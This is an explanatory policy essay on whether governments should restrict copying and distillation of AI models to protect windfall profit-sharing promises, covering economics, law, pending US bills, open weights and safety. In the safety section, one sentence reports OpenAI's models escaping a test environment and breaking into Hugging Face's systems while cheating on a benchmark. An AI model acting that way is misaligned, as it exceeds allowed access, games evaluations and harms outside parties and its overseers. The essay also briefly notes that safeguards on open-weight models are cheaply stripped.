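Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a government with a stake would also have a financial reason to help the companies grow. That could put its interests in conflict with those of its own citizens as customers. In the example of AI work that costs $1 to supply, free copies and plentiful chips cost the developer $24,000 and make buyers $36,000 better off. A government that owned 5% of the developer would lose $1,200, and its accounts would include that loss but not the buyers' gain.

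## Should copying be restricted to protect a windfall?

A government could try to preserve the windfall by making AI harder to copy, instead of redesigning the promise. But a developer earns extreme profits only if it can keep competitors out, which raises prices for buyers and gives the developer power over everyone who depends on its system. The people who receive the donation might have been better off with cheap copies.

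### What exclusivity costs

In the earlier example, a sole developer sells 1,000 units of AI work at $25 each, at a cost of $1 each, for a profit of $24,000. Suppose it has promised the public 20% of that profit, or $4,800. If the government allows copying and chips are plentiful, the price falls to $1 and buyers gain $36,000. If the government restricts copying instead, the developer could not compensate buyers for losing that gain even by giving them its entire $24,000 profit.

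People who buy little AI may still prefer the monopoly. If a group would receive a share *g* of the donation and a share *s* of the gains from lower prices, it does better under the monopoly when 4,800*g* is more than 36,000*s*, or when

*s* < 0.133*g*.

If everyone receives an equal part of the donation, *g* is one half for the poorest half of the world's population, and this group prefers the monopoly if it would get less than 6.7% of the gains from cheap AI under competition. If the whole donation goes to the poorest half, the threshold is 13.3%. The World Inequality Report 2022 put this group's share of world income at 8.5%. If its share of the gains were the same, competition would be better for it than an equal split of the donation, but worse than a donation that went only to the poorest half. Under the 2020 Windfall Function, which takes about a tenth of a profit equal to 2% of GWP,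 competition would be better in both cases.

The group's true share of the gains is hard to guess. A farmer who never uses a chatbot still benefits if AI makes medicine cheaper, but very poor people spend much of their money on food and fuel, which AI may not make cheaper for a long time.

The comparison changes if chips are so scarce that the world can supply only 1,000 units, because the price then stays at $25 with or without copies. Protecting the developer costs buyers nothing in that case, and the public receives $4,800 that chip owners would otherwise have kept. This is the strongest argument for exclusivity, but it holds only while the shortage lasts, and a law passed during the shortage could easily outlast it.

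A government could also allow the copies and collect the same $4,800 by taxing the buyers' gains at about 13%, which would leave the buyers $31,200 better off. The main remaining argument for the monopoly is that governments rarely send tax revenue abroad, while a windfall promise could help people anywhere.

### How much protection does innovation need?

Buyers gain from copies only if somebody pays to build the original. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the idea that innovation peaks at a "sweet spot" between monopoly and intense competition. In 2005 Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues found this pattern among British firms. They explained that close rivals innovate to escape each other's competition, but a firm that is far behind has little reason to catch up if competition will then take away its profit.

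Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may already be near this point. About four frontier companies can earn high profits for a while, until followers take those profits away and the leaders have to innovate again. Even if AI did become a natural monopoly, they would advise governments to do nothing for now.

This argument supports some lead time, but not extending it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $3 billion a year while it has no substitute. The developer recovers its costs in four months. If competitors offer substitutes after six months, it makes $500 million and has good reason to build the model. A law that kept them out for two years would raise its profit to $5 billion, mostly at buyers' expense, though the prospect of that profit might also persuade it to attempt something more ambitious.

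A windfall is also far larger than the reward that today's research needs. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $19 billion a year on research computing, and 1% of gross world product is about 65 times that. If research budgets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, they would reach that level in just under five years. Goldstein and Salib want to share the gains from AI widely, but they see taxation and regulation as the more natural tools.

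### What existing law protects

| Means | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Sales of stolen weights, where courts enforce it | Independent training, and perhaps distillation |
| Terms of service | Training by customers who accepted them | Training by people who got the answers elsewhere |
| Copyright | Very little | Most model outputs |
| Computer-access law | Some use of false accounts | Honest accounts, and defendants abroad |
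| Sanctions | A foreign company's dealings with American suppliers | Publication of its weights |
| Limits on open weights | Releases and official use at home | Releases abroad |
| Security requirements | Theft, wherever the thief is | Distillation and independent training |

Trade-secret law gives a developer no claim against a follower that trains its own model from scratch. It also allows reverse engineering. In 1974 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a company may take apart a product it has lawfully obtained and use what it learns.

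Whether distillation counts as reverse engineering is unsettled. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed, because a distiller sees only the kind of answer any customer can buy. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the opposite view when the distiller knowingly broke terms it had accepted or used fake accounts.

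Both discuss *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor's bots collected tens of millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. Each quote was free, but an appeals court let the claim proceed because taking so many could amount to taking a secret database. Legal Layer concludes that volume and method can make individually lawful requests unlawful. But a distiller doesn't rebuild a database record by record, and Legal Layer acknowledges that nobody has tested the comparison in court.

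Sokhansanj also wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI listed extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics. A developer that could prove a rival had obtained the full reasoning would have a stronger claim than Sokhansanj allowed.

Copyright offers even less protection against copying. American courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author, according to the Congressional Research Service. If someone contributes enough to an answer to own the copyright, that person is more likely to be the customer than the developer, and OpenAI's terms assign rights in the output to the customer anyway. Congress could create a new right in outputs, but Sokhansanj warns that this would let AI companies control what people do with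 text the companies did not write.

Contracts are clearer, but they bind only those who agree to them. Legal Layer reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. A company that trains on answers it found on the open internet hasn't agreed to those terms. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that conversations bought from third parties are also hard to control. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate America's main computer-crime law, though using false accounts to get around a ban may.

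All these claims require a court with power over the defendant. A Chinese company with no American assets or customers could ignore a judgment against it. Moving the case to Europe would not solve the problem, because European law also permits reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. The law firm Steptoe says the EU AI Act's transparency and documentation duties can also undermine the secrecy that a trade-secret claim depends on.

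### American measures against distillation

In April 2026 the White House published a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43 to 0 to approve a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to train another model. The extraction counts as an attack if it evades access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. The definition applies to any foreign company, not only Chinese and Russian ones. A French start-up could therefore face sanctions for breaking Anthropic's terms, while an American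 competitor would not. Elon Musk has testified that his company, xAI, distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to basing sanctions on private contracts, which companies can rewrite whenever they like. Maldonado would limit the bill to account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence, and protect open-source, academic and security research.

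Fedasiuk similarly wants the United States to impose sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. A ban on the technique would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even a successful ban would protect two or three leading companies and hurt every other developer. That might help protect a windfall, but Fedasiuk wants to avoid it.

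Sanctions would also do little to stop companies from releasing copied models. The US government can add a foreign organisation to its Entity List, which generally bars American companies from exporting controlled goods to it without a licence. This can make chips harder for a company to buy, but it doesn't prevent the company from publishing a model online. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation. Zhipu, which was already on the list for other reasons, still published a model in 2026 that came close to the American frontier in cybersecurity.

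A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, argues that these countries can stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5% to 10% as much (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*), but no public measurement supports a figure that low.

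The agencies also want developers to share information about suspicious accounts. Sokhansanj supports this and suggests a targeted exemption from competition law so that developers can share it without legal risk. The exemption would need to be narrow, because competition between these companies keeps prices down.

### Open weights

The United States had no general ban on open-weight models by mid-October, although Zhou describes some bans on government purchases of Chinese ones. In November a joint investigation led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to trace. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committee compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove, although a government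 can locate radio masts more easily than copies of a model.

The committee's first recommendation is to build a competitive American alternative. That might reduce dependence on China, but a cheap American open-weight model would cut the leading developers' profits just as a Chinese one does. The policy needed to protect the country can therefore be the opposite of the one needed to protect a windfall.

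An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) in July argues that open weights lower costs by creating competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and applications as well as model developers. It also argues that they let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia have a commercial interest because they sell the computing that open models run on, but their point about prices agrees with the arithmetic above. The signatories accept that unlawful extraction is a real concern and want narrow legal remedies for it.

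Garicano and Saa-Requejo would go further and deliberately limit any windfall by having middle powers fund an open-weight model. Their case is stronger if Chinese models may not stay cheap and available. The House committee notes that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

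But forcing private developers to be open could backfire. In the theoretical model of Xu and colleagues, a developer may charge a low fee at first because it expects to keep the customer. If the law requires full openness, customers can switch to a rival's AI model so easily that the developer stops trying to keep them and charges a high fee at the start. The higher fee can reduce early use enough to outweigh the benefit of openness. This "openness trap" can disappear if customers can take what they have learned to another AI model.

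### The safety argument

The revenue argument for restricting copies is that they reduce what developers earn, while the safety argument is that people can do harm with them. Politicians often use both. Harrigan talks about spending, while the bill's other sponsor, George Whitesides, says that each month of delay gives more time to build safeguards. A restriction has a safety justification if it would still be worth having when the developer sold every answer at cost and had no profit to protect.

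Copies pose a real danger. According to the House committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer found that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Dario Amodei argues that developers cannot revoke or update weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

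How much distillation adds to the danger is less clear. A student model may pick up its teacher's abilities without its safeguards, but Sokhansanj points out that nobody has measured how often this matters. Sokhansanj's examples include DeepSeek, which built a very strong model with only 150,000 known exchanges with Claude. That example is weaker now that Anthropic has reported over 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July. It still makes sense for CAISI to check, as Sokhansanj proposes, whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open models already provide the same help.

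Fear of being copied could also make developers less careful. A company that expects to lose its lead in three months has reason to shorten testing and release its model quickly. Restricting copying would give it more time, but it might use that time to move further ahead rather than to improve safety. A government that offers protection for this reason should therefore require testing in return.

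Secrecy also creates safety risks. The developer of a closed model decides which outside researchers may examine it and how closely, whereas they can examine an open-weight model without permission. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the open letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed systems could become single points of failure. Closed models can also cause accidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

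A company protected from copying also gains power that it does not share by donating its profits. Recipients of 20% of the profit would get money, but no say in who may use the system, what it refuses to do or which governments it serves. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, AI companies are immensely powerful even though their margins are only about 1%. A company with a legally protected monopoly could have that kind of power and far more money to defend it.

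### Restrictions that safety alone would justify

Strong security for the weights of dangerous closed models clearly passes the test, because criminals could misuse a stolen model whether or not its developer made a profit. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and California makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but neither law sets a fixed standard. Security also works better across borders than a lawsuit, because the developer can act without a foreign court's help. Securing the weights does little against distillation, which copies a model through its answers and needs "an entirely different set of defenses", according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

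Identity checks and action against fraudulent accounts are also justified, at least for models that can help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. The case is weaker for a model that translates contracts, because a copy is hardly more dangerous than the original.

Governments could also justify testing the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights, and delaying or blocking publication if the weights would give attackers substantially more help than they already get from published models. Once Zhipu has published a model, keeping an equally capable American one closed protects few people and may leave defenders worse equipped. An American rule also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing, so a limit on the most dangerous open models would need China's cooperation.

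A property right in ordinary outputs, a ban on distillation as a technique and a ban on all open weights all fail the test. They would restrict harmless copies along with dangerous ones, and their most reliable effect would be protecting developers' prices.

Even a well-justified safety restriction may leave one company as the only seller of a valuable ability. The government would then have created part of that company's profit and could reasonably attach conditions. In the example above, a price cap of $5 would leave the developer a profit of about $7,300 and make buyers about $28,300 better off than at $25. That gain is almost six times the value of the 20% donation. Goldstein and Salib warn that price controls would be especially harmful in an industry that is innovating this quickly, which is a good reason to limit any cap to abilities the government has restricted.
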